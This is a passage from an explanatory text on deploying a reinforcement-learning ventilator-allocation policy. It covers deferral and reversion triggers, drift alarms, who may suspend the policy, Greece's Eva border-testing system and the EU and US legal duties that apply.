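Another possibility, which Ni and colleagues suggest, is to train a policy to use recent experience without changing its weights. For example, a ventilator network could receive the average stay over the past week as an extra input and learn in simulation to favor different patients when stays grow longer. It would then adapt within days, but only to the kinds of change its designers had simulated.

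### Deferring to clinicians and reverting to the protocol

A warning is useful only if it leads to action. *The Evidence Ladder* argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system makes a recommendation, defers, collects more information, restricts the available actions or passes the decision to a person. It also recommends a review, a rollback or a new prospective evaluation after major drift.

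*Deferral* hands over a single decision, while *reversion* puts the whole unit back on the fixed protocol. A hospital might agree on triggers like these before a crisis:

| Signal | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| An essential measurement is missing, or the patient resembles few in the training data | Staff decide about this patient | Triage team |
| Two patients have almost equal claims to the last ventilator | The protocol or a lottery decides | Set in advance |
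| The two-sample test finds a shift | Review within a day | Senior doctor and data team |
| Stays, demand or supply leave the range in which the network beat the protocol in stress tests | Reversion for all new patients | Automatic |
| The data feed fails, or the rankings make no sense | Immediate reversion | Any member of the triage team |

Leaving decisions to clinicians is harder when allocating scarce care than in ordinary treatment. The diuretics policy tested at Michigan left many decisions to clinicians, but each one affected a single patient. If a triage team takes over one patient's case, it still has to place that patient among others ranked by the network. A doctor's judgment is not on the same scale as a Q-value, so the team could compare the patient directly with the lowest-ranked patient due to get a ventilator.

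Some limits should be enforced outside the network. *The Evidence Ladder* warns against expressing firm clinical rules only as large penalties in the reward, because a trained network can still break a rule when gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. If a hospital forbids taking ventilators away from patients, the software should remove that option before the network chooses.

A two-sample test at the 1% level, run on 30 independent occasions, has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. With overlapping 14-day windows the chance is lower, but still too high for every alarm to shut down the policy. If the network's gain is real, an unnecessary week on the protocol leads to about two extra deaths among 84 new patients. But if long stays have pushed the network's normalised survival ten points below the protocol's, a week's delay in reverting leads to about six. The table therefore calls for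 a review after a statistical alarm, and for automatic reversion only when conditions leave the tested range.

A hospital may have to suspend the policy, as the University of Michigan suspended its sepsis alerts in 2020, and it makes sense to let more people suspend it than restart it. Any member of the triage team could suspend it, but a committee that includes clinicians, ethicists and someone independent of the developers would have to approve its return. The hospital should name these people in advance so that staff don't have to decide who has this authority while ventilators are running out.

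The protocol also has to be ready to use, so staff need current SOFA scores for every patient and practice in using them. They may lose that practice if the network has been ranking patients for months. The simplest solution is to keep the protocol running silently behind the network. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe how four American health systems did something similar when they replaced Epic's sepsis model. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background.

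That study also shows why each hospital should do its own silent running first. Although the new model had been adjusted to local data at every site, the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A cutoff copied from one hospital to another could have missed many cases or set off far too many alerts.

Returning to the fixed protocol helps only if that protocol still works. SOFA scores predicted deaths poorly among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, so the protocol needs the same stress tests as the network. The hospital may also want a second fallback, such as a lottery.

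### A system that learned during the crisis

In the summer of 2020, Greece used reinforcement learning to ration a different resource, COVID-19 tests for arriving travelers. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that selected whom to test. It ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until around the end of October. In peak season, about 42,000 households arrived each day and Greece could test roughly 17% of them.

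Eva grouped travelers by country, region, age and sex, and estimated the infection rate in each group from recent tests. It assigned most tests to the groups with the highest estimated rates, but reserved some for groups with little data. Without those tests, it would soon have had no recent data on these groups and could have missed a sudden outbreak. Results came back in 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates every day.

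In peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travelers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive-test rates would have. The researchers calculated these figures by reweighting Eva's results, much as in off-policy evaluation, rather than by running a trial.

Learning during a crisis was practical for Eva partly because it received so many test results. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report about 5,400 tests a day in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, so Eva received more results in two days than the ventilator simulator has patients in two years. Each result also came quickly and fully answered the question of whether the traveler was infected. A ventilated patient may take weeks to recover or die, and the outcome still does not show what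 would have happened without the ventilator.

Exploring also does much less harm in border testing than in ventilator allocation. Suppose Eva moves one test from a group with an infection rate of 0.4% to a little-known group where the rate turns out to be 0.1%. On average, it misses 0.003 infected travelers, or 0.3 after a hundred such tests. In the earlier example, giving a single ventilator to patient C instead of patient D lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.3. A missed traveler may infect others, so exploring at the border still carried some risk. But a traveler who goes without a test usually loses nothing, while a patient who goes without a ventilator may die so that others can learn from it. Unlike putting a patient on a ventilator, using a test also doesn't reduce the next day's supply.

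Random exploration is easy to justify when allocating tests. Greece had originally planned to test travelers entirely at random. For ventilators, random exploration is defensible mainly when the protocol already treats patients as equals, as in a tie.

Eva's designers still kept people involved. They met Greek officials and scientists twice a week, and used simple groups and risk scores they could explain to people without technical training. Eva chose whom to test, but officials made the final decisions on which countries' travelers had to show a negative test before arrival, because they wanted to weigh other factors too.

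### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act lists patient triage in emergency healthcare among its high-risk uses, and software that allocates ventilators in a crisis would probably qualify. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to monitor the system's performance and assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

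The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts leaving a decision with serious effects on someone entirely to a computer, so a triage officer who approves every ranking without looking at it may not satisfy that rule. Software that guides treatment can also count as a medical device under existing European rules, which require separate evidence that it is safe.

A 2024 US rule under the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The ventilator network's fairness term uses patients' race, and nearly every version of triage uses age or chronic illness, so hospitals would have to examine both.

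US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A short decision tree might meet that condition, but a transformer whose ranking of one patient depends on everyone else in the unit would be much less likely to. If the software is a device, its maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future updates in advance. Without an approved plan, retraining the network for a new disease could require a new review during the crisis.
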